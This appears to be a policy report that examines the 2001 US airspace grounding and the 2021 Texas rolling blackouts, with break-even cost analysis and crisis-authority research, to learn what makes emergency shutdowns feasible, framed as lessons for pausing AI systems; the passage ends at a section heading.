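# What made past deliberate shutdowns of networks and grids politically feasible, and what they imply for switching off AI in an emergency

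## What a deliberate shutdown is and what it needs

A deliberate shutdown is a decision to stop a system that many people rely on and that could have kept running. Aviation authorities have grounded whole fleets, electricity companies have cut power to millions of customers, and governments have switched off the internet across entire countries. This report examines what made those decisions possible because AI models have now been withdrawn or paused too.

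A deliberate shutdown differs from a failure or an attack, though all three can look the same to the people who lose service. If a storm brings down a power line, the blackout is a failure. An engineer who cuts off one district to save the rest of the grid is carrying out a deliberate shutdown. An attack can also lead to a deliberate shutdown. In May 2017 WannaCry, malicious software that locked files and demanded a ransom, spread through Britain's National Health Service. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, recounts that some hospital trusts switched off their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. A deliberate shutdown also differs from permanent closure, because whoever orders it expects to turn the system back on, and people will tolerate many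 short interruptions that they would fight if they were permanent.

Four kinds of deliberate shutdown make up most of the record. A ground stop is an order that holds aircraft on the ground; on 11 September 2001 a further order required those already in the air to land. Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some electricity customers to keep demand from exceeding supply and collapsing the grid. An internet shutdown is a deliberate cut or severe slowing of internet or mobile service, usually on a government's order. A change freeze is the mildest of the four, because the system keeps running but nobody may alter it for a set period.

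### Political feasibility

Philosophers such as Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, call an outcome feasible, roughly, when people have the power to make it happen. More specifically, a shutdown is politically feasible if those in charge can order it, have it obeyed, and sustain it without being overruled or removed. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Operators may ignore a minister's valid order, or they may comply at once, only for a court to restore service the next morning. Feasibility therefore depends on how long the shutdown must last. A government that could ground every aircraft for an afternoon might not survive doing so for a month.

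Five questions bring out what a particular shutdown needed:

1. Who may order the stop? The quickest arrangement is standing authority, a power that somebody assigned before the emergency, so that no one has to seek new permission during it.
2. Who can carry it out? This is easiest where the system has a chokepoint, a place or organisation through which most of its activity passes.
3. What evidence is enough? Someone has to settle how sure to be before acting, usually while the facts are still coming in.
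4. Who bears the cost? The people who lose service are often not the people whom the feared harm would have hit. Much depends on whether they have a fallback, meaning an older, simpler or manual system that can take over.
5. How does it end? Unless there is a date or a condition for restarting, the argument about lifting the stop begins on its first day.

### The cost test

The question about evidence has a partial answer in arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the feared harm arrives if nobody stops the system, *L* the size of that harm, *e* the share of it that the stop would avert, and *C* the cost of stopping. On average a stop pays when

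*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

and the chance at which it exactly pays for itself, the break-even probability, is *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault may be about to spread through a country's payment network. Stopping the network for a day would cost $200 million. If the fault spread, it would do $10 billion of damage, half of which the stop would prevent. The break-even probability is $200 million divided by $5 billion, or 4 per cent. An official who puts the chance of the fault spreading at 10 per cent should stop the network, because the expected saving of $500 million exceeds the cost. If the chance is 2 per cent, the official should keep the network running, because the expected saving is only $100 million.

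Small changes in the assumptions move the threshold a long way. If the stop has to last five days at the same daily cost, and the extra days avert no further losses, the break-even probability rises from 4 to 20 per cent. Disobedience also matters because it can lower *e*. An order that half the banks ignore might cost half as much, but it may avert almost nothing if the fault can still spread through the banks that stay open. When *C* is larger than *e* × *L*, the threshold exceeds 100 per cent, so no evidence about the danger would make the stop worth its cost.

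Analysts of aviation security already use this sum. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, multiplied the probability of a successful attack by the loss it would cause and by the reduction in risk that a security measure brings, then subtracted the cost of the measure. They applied this to three American defences against a repeat of the 11 September hijackings. A light barrier that guards the cockpit while its door is open would pay for itself if, without it, attackers would succeed more than once in 200 years, a yearly chance of 0.5 per cent. Arming pilots would pay above 2 per cent a year. The air marshal service, at $1.2 billion a year, would need to face more than two otherwise successful attacks every year. (That last threshold is a rate, which is why it can exceed one; the chance of a single feared event cannot.)

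The method is attractive because nobody has to estimate the probability of an attack first. The analyst supplies a threshold, and the person in charge decides, on expert advice, whether the true probability is above or below it. This is easier than estimating the probability but still requires judgment. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a law-review critique, says that the US Office of Management and Budget strongly recommends that agencies report break-even values. It also describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposal to take an upper or lower bound from harms that regulators have already priced when nobody can quantify a benefit directly. This helps little with an unprecedented harm, because there are few comparable harms to draw on.

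The test also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. Stewart and Mueller defend this on the usual ground that a government can absorb losses that would ruin an individual, so it should go by the average. They add that the formula can accommodate risk aversion. Their defence weakens as *L* grows, and if even a state could not absorb the harm, there is a good case for acting at a lower probability than *C* / (*e* × *L*).

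### Why a stop that passes the test can still be impossible

The official who stops the payment network on a 10 per cent chance that the fault will spread is right, by the arithmetic. Yet nine times in ten the fault would not have spread anyway, and the country will seem to have paid $200 million for nothing. In the tenth case the stop prevents damage, but the public sees only whatever damage still occurred. The cost is certain and visible in every case, while the benefit can be judged only by comparison with what would have happened without the stop.

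The sum also leaves out who pays the costs. If $200 million is spread over 100 million people, each pays $2, and few will write to their representative about it. If four companies split it equally, each loses $50 million and has a strong reason to hire lawyers.

Political scientists have studied this problem in disaster policy and disagree about its cause. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US disaster spending with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. Voters may not have to be short-sighted to behave this way. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, modeled fully rational voters who know that politicians spend too little on prevention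 but cannot see politicians' motives. In the model, these voters punish an incumbent who spends more.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that we cannot infer what people want from election returns. In large national surveys, they found that a large majority of Americans supported more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief and rewarded candidates for it, even when the questions made the trade-offs explicit. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other ballot measures. They suggest that voters seldom hear about prevention, and that officials do not advertise it because they wrongly assume voters do not care.

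This is good news for anyone who wants to build flood defences, and I would not carry it over to shutdowns without a discount.

 

Prevention spending costs each taxpayer a little and inconveniences hardly anyone, whereas a shutdown strands particular people on a particular day. Everyone hears about the shutdown, but the harm it averted gets little attention.

### Authority in a crisis

Most shutdown orders come in a crisis. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) defines a crisis as a serious threat to a system's basic structures or values that forces vital decisions under time pressure and great uncertainty. Power tends to move to the top under those conditions. *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands* (Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers, 2024) describes a "centralization reflex", the belief that crises are handled better when power is held at the top. It adds that this gives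 leaders who want more power a reason to call things crises.

Chatham House compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack and the Covid-19 pandemic. For each, it looked at how people framed the event, who held authority and whether others accepted it, what procedures already existed, and whether the main actors' incentives lined up. In a crisis, authority tends to concentrate for a while, and those who hold it can bypass the points where others could normally block a decision. But they still need a legal mandate, a forum or an emergency procedure to act through, and if others contest their authority, the response fragments or stalls. Crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch". Central banks and finance ministries already had powers and staff in 2008, whereas the World Health Organization had no means of enforcement in 2020 and did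 not gain any during the emergency.

The paper draws on only three crises, chosen because they differed, and its purpose is to argue for preparation. Evidence from pandemic law points the same way, though. Houlihan and Underwood (2021), in *Emergency Law Responses and the Covid-19 Pandemic*, report that about 90 per cent of constitutions contain emergency provisions, but only a handful expressly mention health emergencies. They cite a 2020 survey of 106 countries in which a slight majority of governments relied on ordinary legislation instead. Some of those laws already existed, such as Australia's Biosecurity Act of 2015. Legislatures passed others after the virus arrived, which let them fit the law to the event but sometimes led to hasty drafting and missing safeguards. So legislatures can sometimes act during a slow emergency, but one that unfolds in an afternoon leaves them no time.

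Governments often create new authority after one crisis and have it ready for a later one. After a fireworks factory exploded in Enschede in 2000, killing 23 people, and a fire in a Volendam bar killed 14 more, the Dutch government set up 25 "safety regions", each with a mayor who would direct the response to an emergency. The law creating them came into force in 2010. Boin and colleagues describe how these mayors later played a dominant part in carrying out the national response to Covid-19.

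Standing authority has its own dangers. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) counted 99 governments that had declared a state of emergency over COVID-19 by 10 May 2020. Bjørnskov and Voigt's earlier work had found that governments are more likely to declare an emergency when the constitution makes it easier to do so. It had also found that natural disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, after adjusting for the number of people affected. This correlation does not prove that the powers caused deaths, but it is a reason not to assume that officials will use them well.

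Concentrated power does not stay unchecked for long either. In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed more than a hundred countries and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments restrained national leaders during the pandemic. They argue that the familiar idea of an unchecked executive comes from national security crises. In a pandemic, events move slowly, information is scattered and local governments have to do much of the work, so the central government is weaker. A shutdown can start out like a security crisis and become more like a pandemic. In the first hours, a few people may hold most of the information and take all of the initiative. After some weeks, others have formed their own view of the danger, and the harm the shutdown has done is apparent. The Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte had extremely high approval ratings after the first wave of Covid-19,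 but Boin and colleagues describe trust in national politicians almost disappearing in the waves that followed.

Expiry dates are the usual legal remedy for this problem. According to Houlihan and Underwood, most constitutions end emergency powers automatically, usually after two to six months, and Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023) records automatic expiry for most of the pandemic declarations it covers. An expiry date means that supporters of a measure must win a vote to continue it, rather than opponents having to win one to end it.

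### Why successful cases mislead

What the best-known shutdowns had in common is not a reliable guide to what a shutdown needs, because studying only cases that reached the outcome of interest biases the conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and each gave a different answer from the original.

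We can't tell whether standing authority helped make shutdowns feasible by studying only the ones that went ahead. We also need to look at occasions when a shutdown was worth considering but no order came. For example, an official might have held standing authority in nine of ten shutdowns that went ahead. If an official also held it on nine of ten occasions when no order came, it made no visible difference. If an official held it on only two of those ten, it probably mattered.

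The other ten are hard to find because a shutdown that nobody ordered leaves little record unless a disaster follows and an inquiry documents it. Cases in which officials hesitated, did nothing and turned out to be right mostly go unrecorded. A collection of missed shutdowns will therefore over-represent cases where a shutdown would have helped, and will make hesitation look more foolish than it was.

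Whether a shutdown succeeded also depends on how success is defined. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, traces some of the disputes in that field to disagreement over how to define the outcome and which cases to compare. The same disputes can arise over shutdowns. If a government cuts off the internet and a court restores it three days later, the case is a success in a study of whether leaders can order a shutdown, but a failure in a study of whether they can sustain one.

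## How US air traffic was grounded on 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda hijackers seized four American airliners, flying two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped all takeoffs and then ordered every civil aircraft in the air to land. This shutdown is better documented than most because the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, subpoenaed the control-room tapes. The tapes also cover decisions that officials discussed that morning but never made, which allows some comparison between those decisions and the ones they did make.

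### From local stops to an empty sky

The FAA's 22 regional centers handled aircraft between airports. A national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, managed the flow of traffic, and headquarters in Washington was responsible for the whole system. The regional centers ordered the first stops.

American Airlines Flight 11 hit the North Tower at 8:46. Controllers in Boston had known for about 20 minutes that hijackers were aboard, but nobody had halted other traffic. United Airlines Flight 175 hit the South Tower at 9:03. At about the same time, a Boston manager reported that the hijackers on the first aircraft seemed to have used the plural, "we have planes". According to the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), Boston Center told its regional office that it was stopping all departures in its area. New York Center declared "ATC zero", which meant no aircraft could take off,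 land or pass through its airspace.

Wider orders followed. The times below are Eastern and come from an FAA chronology, except the last. That one comes from *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), an account based on FAA files in the National Archives.

| Time | Order |
|---|---|
| 9:04 | Boston Center stops departures in New England and eastern New York State |
| 9:06 | No takeoffs for New York airspace from airports in the Northeast |
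| 9:08 | No takeoffs for New York airspace from anywhere in the country |
| 9:25 | National ground stop: no civil takeoffs, whatever the destination |
| 9:45 | All aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport as soon as practical |
| 10:39 | Formal notice halting takeoffs and landings at all airports |
| 11:06 | Advisory 036, suspending operations throughout the national airspace |

By 9:25 the Command Center knew that two airliners had hit the World Trade Center, that controllers had lost track of a third, American 77, and that a hijacker had spoken of "planes". A Command Center manager asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop. While executives there were still discussing it, the Command Center ordered one. American 77 hit the Pentagon at 9:37, and the Command Center learned of the crash from television at 9:42. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney,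 then ordered all FAA facilities to tell every airborne aircraft to land.

Counts of the aircraft in the air at the time run from about 4,300 to 4,873; the FAA settled on 4,546. Accounts also disagree about when the last of them landed. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001), an article in an aviation trade magazine, put the last airliner down at 2:07 p.m. A follow-up by AIN (2007) gives the FAA's official time as 2:16, probably a slip for 12:16. The FAA's chronology has the airspace over the 48 contiguous states clear at 12:15. Monte Belger, the agency's acting deputy administrator that day, testified to 12:16, and Dwyre gives the same minute. A quarter past twelve is therefore the best answer for the mainland, since AIN cites only field reports and observations for its later time. (Honolulu was still taking in diverted Pacific flights at 10:45 p.m.)

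### Who gave the order

It was Sliney's first day as national operations manager, though his air traffic career had begun in 1964. Several more senior people have claimed or received credit for the landing order.

Nine days after the attacks, Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta told Congress that he had called the FAA and told it to bring all the planes down. *The Forrest Gump of the FAA?* (Driscoll, 2002) reproduces his testimony. The Washington Post then ran a dramatic version in which Mineta shouted the order down the phone to Belger. In the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2003), Mineta again said that he had given "the final order", at about 9:45. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, wrote that he himself had prompted the order. Time's *The Day the FAA Stopped the World* credited Jane Garvey, the FAA administrator, with the national ground stop, but Garvey credited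 Mineta with the whole shutdown in her *Statement of Jane F. Garvey, Administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration* to a Senate committee.

Green (2002), in *How Bob Woodward made Norman Mineta a false hero*, disputed the Post's story within months. Three former Commission staff members, Farmer, Azzarello and Kara (2008), in *Real Heroes, Fake Stories*, rejected both Mineta's and Clarke's versions and wrote that Sliney had acted on his own initiative after hearing about the Pentagon. The strongest support for their version is *FAA Awareness*, a staff account that cites a Command Center telephone transcript for both the 9:42 television report and the order that followed, while the rival claims rest on memory.

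Most likely, Mineta did tell the FAA to land every plane, and Sliney acted without waiting for his order. Belger told the Commission that people at the Transportation Department were reaching the same conclusion at the same time.

Politicians seldom compete for credit for a decision that is hurting them, so the competition over this one suggests that it was not politically damaging. A Secretary who said the order was his also had no reason to reverse it. Sliney testified that the decision had neither helped nor harmed his career. He had heard second-hand that somebody was surprised by it.

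### The authority Sliney had, and the authority he lacked

Senator Slade Gorton, a member of the Commission, suggested to Sliney that the two national orders were, at one level, not his to make. Sliney agreed, but said he had believed he had the authority that day because his job was to keep the national airspace running safely and efficiently. The national ground stop only extended the regional ones. Belger backed him, saying that the Command Center made ground-stop decisions every day, though never on this scale.

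The FAA already had broad legal authority to ground air traffic. A federal statute lets it assign the use of airspace by order to keep aircraft safe, and federal regulations require pilots to follow air traffic control instructions except in an emergency. The order needed neither a presidential signature nor a declared state of emergency. However, no one had given Sliney this authority with such an order in mind. The order to land went well beyond routine, and Sliney said it came from the advice of supervisors and specialists on the floor who were "searching for something more to do".

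Under the rules of the time, a request for military fighters had to go from FAA headquarters to the Pentagon's command center and then to the office of the Secretary of Defense. At 9:36 Cleveland's controllers, who were tracking the fourth hijacked aircraft, United 93, asked whether anyone had requested fighters. The FAA's Command Center replied that people further up had to decide. At 9:49 it told FAA headquarters that somebody would have to make that decision within about ten minutes, and headquarters replied that "everybody just left the room". FAA headquarters never asked the military for help with United 93, which crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after its passengers fought the hijackers.

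Within the same half hour, and with much the same information, the FAA carried out the most drastic traffic order in its history but failed to request fighters by telephone. The main difference was that one person on the operations floor could issue the order, while the request needed approval from people who were busy elsewhere. The comparison isn't perfect, because sending fighters after an airliner raises the question of shooting it down, and officials might hesitate over that whatever the procedure.

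Authority does not explain every failure that morning. At 9:16 Boston Center asked the Command Center to warn pilots nationwide to secure their cockpits. A warning would have had almost no downside, and the hijackers did not take over United 93 until 12 minutes later, at 9:28. Commission staff found no evidence that Command Center managers told any center to pass on the warning, and Sliney testified that the request never reached him.

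It was still unclear after the attacks who could ask for fighters. In 2004, while Sliney was managing approach control for New York, an unidentified aircraft flew towards the city. The air defence command asked whether he was requesting military intervention, and he did not know if he was allowed to. By the time he had an answer, the aircraft, which was on a photography flight, had passed Manhattan.

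### SCATANA, the plan that officials had forgotten

The government already had a plan for clearing the skies, called Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids (SCATANA). It dated from 1971 and replaced earlier Cold War plans. According to AIN, once a defence emergency was confirmed, controllers would send all non-military aircraft to diversion airports, and flights would then resume in the order set by a wartime priority list headed by the US President and the Canadian Prime Minister.

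Controllers had rehearsed a shutdown between 1960 and 1962, when the United States and Canada grounded civil aircraft for five to twelve hours in each of three exercises called Sky Shield. The largest cancelled 2,900 passenger flights and affected 125,000 passengers, but airlines and airports had more than two months' notice, and some used the time to hold open days. The third exercise was more relevant to 2001 because, according to Mola's *The Day Nobody Flew*, it was North America's only test of clearing live airspace at short notice, with Air Force training jets standing in for airliners. Controllers soon stopped practising. In November 1979 officials began to activate SCATANA after a false alarm at the air defence command, but halted it before it took full effect.

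On 11 September the authorities carried out SCATANA's key steps without formally invoking it. According to AIN, this was because FAA officials probably did not know the plan existed; the agency later retrieved it from its archives. The improvised actions closely resembled those in the plan, so the plan was evidently not essential. Invoking it would have required someone to confirm a defence emergency, and the air defence commanders spent much of the morning following up reports of aircraft that had already crashed or had never been hijacked.

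SCATANA covered navigation aids because a defender might want to switch off radio beacons that enemy bombers could steer by. Switching them off in 2001 would have done harm, because thousands of civilian crews needed guidance to airports they had not planned to use, while the attackers were flying in clear weather towards large landmarks. The satellite navigation signal stayed on at full accuracy throughout.

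In 2006 the Defense Department replaced SCATANA with the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic plan, reusing the name of an earlier plan. The new plan divides responsibilities among the military, the FAA and the homeland security agencies, and keeps a priority list for flights.

### Why people obeyed

Pilots had good reason to want to land. Smithsonian magazine's *A Price Too High* describes a private pilot from Michigan, an hour short of his destination in Maryland, who landed at an airport outside Washington after a controller told him to land at once. Airline crews received the order from both controllers and their own companies, which sent text messages to cockpits. Airline representatives were in the Command Center. Some carriers were stricter than the FAA, including Continental, which ordered 100 diversions. The airlines fought the groundings over volcanic ash in 2010, but on the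 morning of 11 September American and United had each lost two aircraft, and Delta could not at first account for all of its own.

Compliance weakened over the following days. Once the FAA allowed crews to reposition empty aircraft, some private operators gave false callsigns so they could take off. On 12 September two F-16s escorted a small Cessna to the ground in West Virginia, and unconfirmed reports suggested at least a dozen similar cases. The government could enforce the order against a few offenders, but would have struggled if airlines had also disobeyed it.

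Canada chose to take on part of the burden of the shutdown. Its transport minister approved clearing Canadian airspace too. Transport Canada records that it turned 270 transatlantic flights back to Europe and had another 224, carrying more than 33,000 passengers, land at Canadian airports. Flights without enough fuel to return had to land somewhere. Steve Brown, then the FAA's head of air traffic services, says in AIN's *Thinking on the fly*, an interview for the 25th anniversary, that the two countries' control systems were largely interoperable and their staff were used to working together.

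### Why it took only two and a half hours

Controllers landed most of the aircraft in the air within the first hour. Government Executive's *Transportation Secretary occupies an unlikely space* (2002) reports that they directed 700 aircraft to land within four minutes and another 2,800 landed in the next 54 minutes.

This was perhaps one and a half times the controllers' ordinary pace, and probably less. A typical weekday had about 40,000 commercial flights, which over 18 hours is roughly 2,200 landings an hour before counting private aircraft. The ground stop helped because no new flights had joined the queue since 9:25. Every aircraft in the air would have had to land within hours anyway, as fuel ran out, so the order brought forward landings that crews and controllers already knew how to carry out.

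Controllers also had practice at doing this quickly, because thunderstorms regularly force them to hold, reroute and divert traffic. Levin (2002), in *For air traffic controllers, a historic achievement*, likens the task that day to handling violent weather over the entire country at once. The weather was in fact excellent. The country had 460 airports with control towers and more than 15,000 without, and for most airliners the first suitable airport was their original destination. Only three Southwest aircraft landed somewhere else. Parking was a tighter constraint than the number of airports. Gates at the major airports filled within minutes, and aircraft queued on the taxiways.

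### Flying again

Brown remembers the shutdown as easier than the restart. One manager could stop the traffic, but restarting it meant persuading the National Security Council, the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Department. Brown proposed reopening as early as the next morning, and recalls "a lot of argumentation and a lot of presentations". His first requests included flights carrying organs for transplant and flights taking women in late pregnancy from Alaskan villages to clinics, which were easy to defend because the risk was low and the need obvious. According to Garvey, every later expansion also required agreement that the new safeguards matched the threat.

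On Wednesday 12 September, diverted flights could continue to their destinations, and airlines could move empty aircraft. At 11 a.m. on Thursday, about 49 hours after the landing order, Mineta reopened the airspace to commercial flights. Airports still had to pass an 11-point security check, which included Department of Transportation requirements to clear and search their terminals. Fewer than 100 had passed that morning, and at least 200 had by mid-afternoon. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA kept foreign airlines out until they could show they met the new rules.

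Flights resumed unevenly. Northwest halted its flights again on Thursday evening after security scares. Crop-dusters returned on Friday but lost permission two days later, when the FAA disclosed threats that terrorists might use such aircraft to spread chemicals. They were allowed to fly again on the 18th, provided they kept away from the busiest airspace. A week after the attacks, about 60 per cent of commercial flights were operating.

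Private pilots flying by sight waited longest to fly again. In *FAA Administrator Jane Garvey’s Remarks at AOPA 2001*, a speech to an association of aircraft owners and pilots, Garvey assured members that they were not the risk, but said that intelligence agencies saw private aviation as the "least-managed and potentially largest fleet of weapons" in the country. Business aviation did better, with a trade association representative inside the Command Center. The association negotiated the return of flights under instrument rules and asked its members to lobby Congress and the White House to allow the remaining flights.

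### The bill

Nobody can fully separate the cost of the grounding from the cost of the attacks. Passengers were frightened and would have cancelled in large numbers whatever the FAA did. On 18 September one airline's first shuttle from Washington to New York carried four people. Within a week of the attacks Continental announced 12,000 layoffs and US Airways 11,000. In the same week Midway Airlines, already in bankruptcy protection, announced it was closing and laid off its remaining 1,700 employees. The grounding contributed to all of this, but so did fear, slower security checks and an already weakening economy.

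The cost of the stop alone can be estimated roughly. About 1.6 million people flew on a typical weekday, so two days without service meant about 3.2 million lost journeys. If each lost journey cost the passenger and the airline a combined $500, which is only an assumption, the total was $1.6 billion.

Congress moved quickly to compensate the airlines. Members introduced a $15 billion rescue bill two days after the attacks, and on 22 September President Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act. The act offered airlines up to $10 billion in loan guarantees and up to $5 billion in grants for losses from the ground stop and for losses the attacks caused through the end of the year. It also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance cover and created a federal fund for victims and families who gave up the right to sue.

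Nobody had promised airlines the money when the order went out, so it cannot explain why they obeyed, but it did leave them little reason to attack the order afterwards. The grants were for air carriers, so smaller businesses such as airshows and crop-dusters could not claim them, even though the cancelled Reno Air Races alone had been worth some $40 million in revenue to the city. A month after the attacks, the House Committee on Small Business was still examining whether small firms were grounded, in *September 11, 2001 Plus 30* (2001).

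### Was it worth it?

The grounding probably prevented none of the attacks known to have been planned for that day. All four hijacked aircraft had taken off before the first crash, the last at 8:42, and by the time Sliney ordered everyone to land, three had hit their targets and hijackers controlled the fourth. The grounding could have averted a disaster only if there was a fifth team of hijackers, either in the air or waiting to board. Mineta told the Commission that evidence of other thwarted attacks was "speculative at best".

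Even so, the case for grounding flights was strong given what officials knew at 9:42. Three airliners had crashed in under an hour, hijackers controlled a fourth, and the FAA was receiving reports of others, most of them false. If another attack would have cost $40 billion and a grounding would have averted half of that, a stop costing $1.6 billion was worthwhile if the probability of another attack was above 8 per cent. Counting the entire $5 billion in grants as the cost of the grounding raises that threshold to 25 per cent, and an official could reasonably have thought a further attack likelier than that. Landing every flight also made it easier to search for missing aircraft. Time reports that the FAA at one point could not account for seven. Four had crashed, and finding the other three took another hour and a half.

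The case for keeping aircraft grounded for a second day is weaker. By Tuesday afternoon every aircraft was on the ground where police could search it, and the remaining danger was that more hijackers would board when flights resumed. On the same assumptions, one more day cost $800 million and was justified only if there was at least a 4 per cent chance that an attack would otherwise come and that searches and guards alone would not stop it. The extra day may have been justified, but public accounts show agencies arguing over whether safeguards were adequate, with little sign that anyone weighed the remaining risk against the cost of each day.

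The grounding of private flights was the hardest to justify. Light aircraft carry far less fuel than airliners and can do much less damage, yet their pilots were grounded for longer and received none of the financial aid given to the airlines. Officials could keep them grounded with little political risk.

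## How grid operators cut power on purpose

North American grid operators have written authority to cut power, whereas Ben Sliney could only believe that he had the authority to land every aircraft. The operators also use theirs more often. Texas alone has ordered rotating outages, in which areas take turns without power, four times, according to ECOnews' *What is a rolling blackout?* (2026). The largest, in February 2021, probably saved the Texas grid from collapse. It also left people without heat for days in freezing weather, and within five weeks the system's top officials had left their jobs or were about to.

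### Why supply and demand have to match

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations must constantly match their output to what customers are using. Most generators are heavy machines spinning in step with one another, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which in North America should be 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If customers draw more than the stations supply, the extra energy comes from the machines' momentum, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid. The official inquiry into the Texas cuts, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), compares frequency to a patient's pulse.

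A small dip in grid frequency does no harm, but a deeper one can damage turbines, so their owners fit relays that disconnect a machine before it breaks. In Texas, a generator's relay could act once the frequency had stayed at or below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes. At 58.4 Hz it could act after 30 seconds, and at 57.5 Hz immediately. Every generator that disconnects makes the power shortage worse for the others, so a strained grid can black out completely in minutes. Restarting it takes far longer, because most power stations need outside electricity to start. Engineers have to begin with the few that don't and rebuild the grid section by section.

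Grid operators can stop a fall in grid frequency by cutting off customers, either automatically or manually. In automatic load shedding, relays disconnect selected lines when the frequency drops to a preset level, typically within half a second. Texas set its relays to drop at least 5 per cent of demand at 59.3 Hz, 15 per cent in total by 58.9 Hz and 25 per cent by 58.5 Hz. In manual load shedding, an operator tells the local utilities how many megawatts to cut, and they choose the lines. This is slower, but the utilities can spare hospitals and rotate the outages between districts. Operators try to keep the two sets of lines separate, because the relays cannot reduce demand by disconnecting a line that is already off.

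Sometimes there is enough power overall, but the lines into one area cannot carry it. An overloaded line may disconnect and shift its flow onto neighbouring lines, which may then fail too. Cutting power helps only where it reduces the flow on the overloaded lines, whereas a cut almost anywhere on the grid can stop a falling frequency.

### Who may order a cut and who must obey

American reliability standards were voluntary until the 2003 Northeast blackout led Congress to make them enforceable. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They apply in Texas too, although the state keeps its grid largely separate from its neighbours' and avoids most other federal regulation of electricity.

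NERC's *Transmission Operations*, one of these standards, says that operators "shall act" to keep their part of the grid reliable, either directly or by issuing instructions. An operator who lets the grid collapse to spare customers an outage has broken a rule. Utilities and generating companies must carry out the instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A company that cannot comply must tell the operator and keep evidence, such as logs or voice recordings, to show an auditor what it did. A second standard, NERC's *Reliability Coordination*, imposes the same duty to obey the coordinators who oversee whole regions.

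The exceptions do not include cost, customer anger or a utility's opinion that the cut is unnecessary. The standards also do not require a governor's approval or a declared emergency.

Utilities also have to be able to carry out orders to cut power. NERC's *Load Shedding Plans* (2010), an older standard, required operators to have plans for manual cuts and be able to carry them out in time. In the central United States, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) rehearses load-shedding instructions with its members every month. Most Texas utilities held drills too, but the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), cancelled its own winter drills in 2020 because of the pandemic.

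### Texas, 15 February 2021

ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues about the cold on 28 January, and at 9:21 a.m. on Sunday 14 February ERCOT told the state's Public Utility Commission that it might have to declare an emergency that day. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW at 8 p.m. Two hours later, power stations began to fail in large numbers, mostly because equipment had frozen. The grid lost about 6,000 MW of generation over three hours, and ERCOT could import no more than 1,220 MW through its links to other grids.

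At 12:15 a.m. ERCOT declared the first level of emergency and asked customers who had agreed to reduce their use on request to do so. It declared the second level at 1:07 and the third, which allows compulsory cuts, at 1:20. The figures below come from FERC and NERC.

| Time (a.m.) | Frequency | Order | Total ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.944 Hz | Cut 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 | 59.820 Hz | Cut 1,000 MW more | 2,000 MW |
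| 1:50 | 59.496 Hz | Cut 3,000 MW more | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 | 59.306 Hz | Cut 3,500 MW more | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 | Rising | Cut 2,000 MW more | 10,500 MW |

After the first cut, the frequency was back at 60 Hz by 1:26. Between 1:35 and 1:49, the grid lost another 3,200 MW of generation, more than the first two orders combined could offset. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz and the nine-minute timers on the generators started. If they had run out, about 17,000 MW more would have disconnected, potentially blacking out the entire grid.

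The frequency fell to a low of 59.304 Hz at 1:54. (ERCOT reported 59.302 Hz in an early account.) It rose back above 59.4 Hz at 1:55, after 4 minutes and 23 seconds below that level, and passed 60 Hz at 2:02.

Accounts differ on whether the automatic relays operated. FERC and NERC found that they cut about 276 MW, even though the recorded frequency stayed just above their 59.3 Hz setting. A few relays probably acted slightly early, since they are not perfectly precise. The full first block would have cut about 3,000 MW.

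With hindsight, the operators should have ordered a bigger cut sooner. They waited 25 minutes between the first order and the second, and the frequency was falling for at least ten of those minutes. But at 1:26 they had good reason to think that 1,000 MW was enough, and a bigger cut would have left more people without power in the cold to guard against failures that had not yet happened. FERC and NERC concluded that the operators had acted correctly.

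At 2:30 ERCOT allowed utilities to reconnect 1,500 MW, but power stations kept failing, and by 7 p.m. the cuts had reached 20,000 MW. ERCOT cancelled the last of its orders at 12:42 a.m. on Thursday, after more than 70 hours. The grids to the north and east had the same weather, but they could import nearly 13,000 MW from regions that were not freezing. To cover shortages, the northern grid cut at most 2,718 MW and the eastern grid at most 700 MW, for a few hours each.

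### Pricing the cut against a collapse

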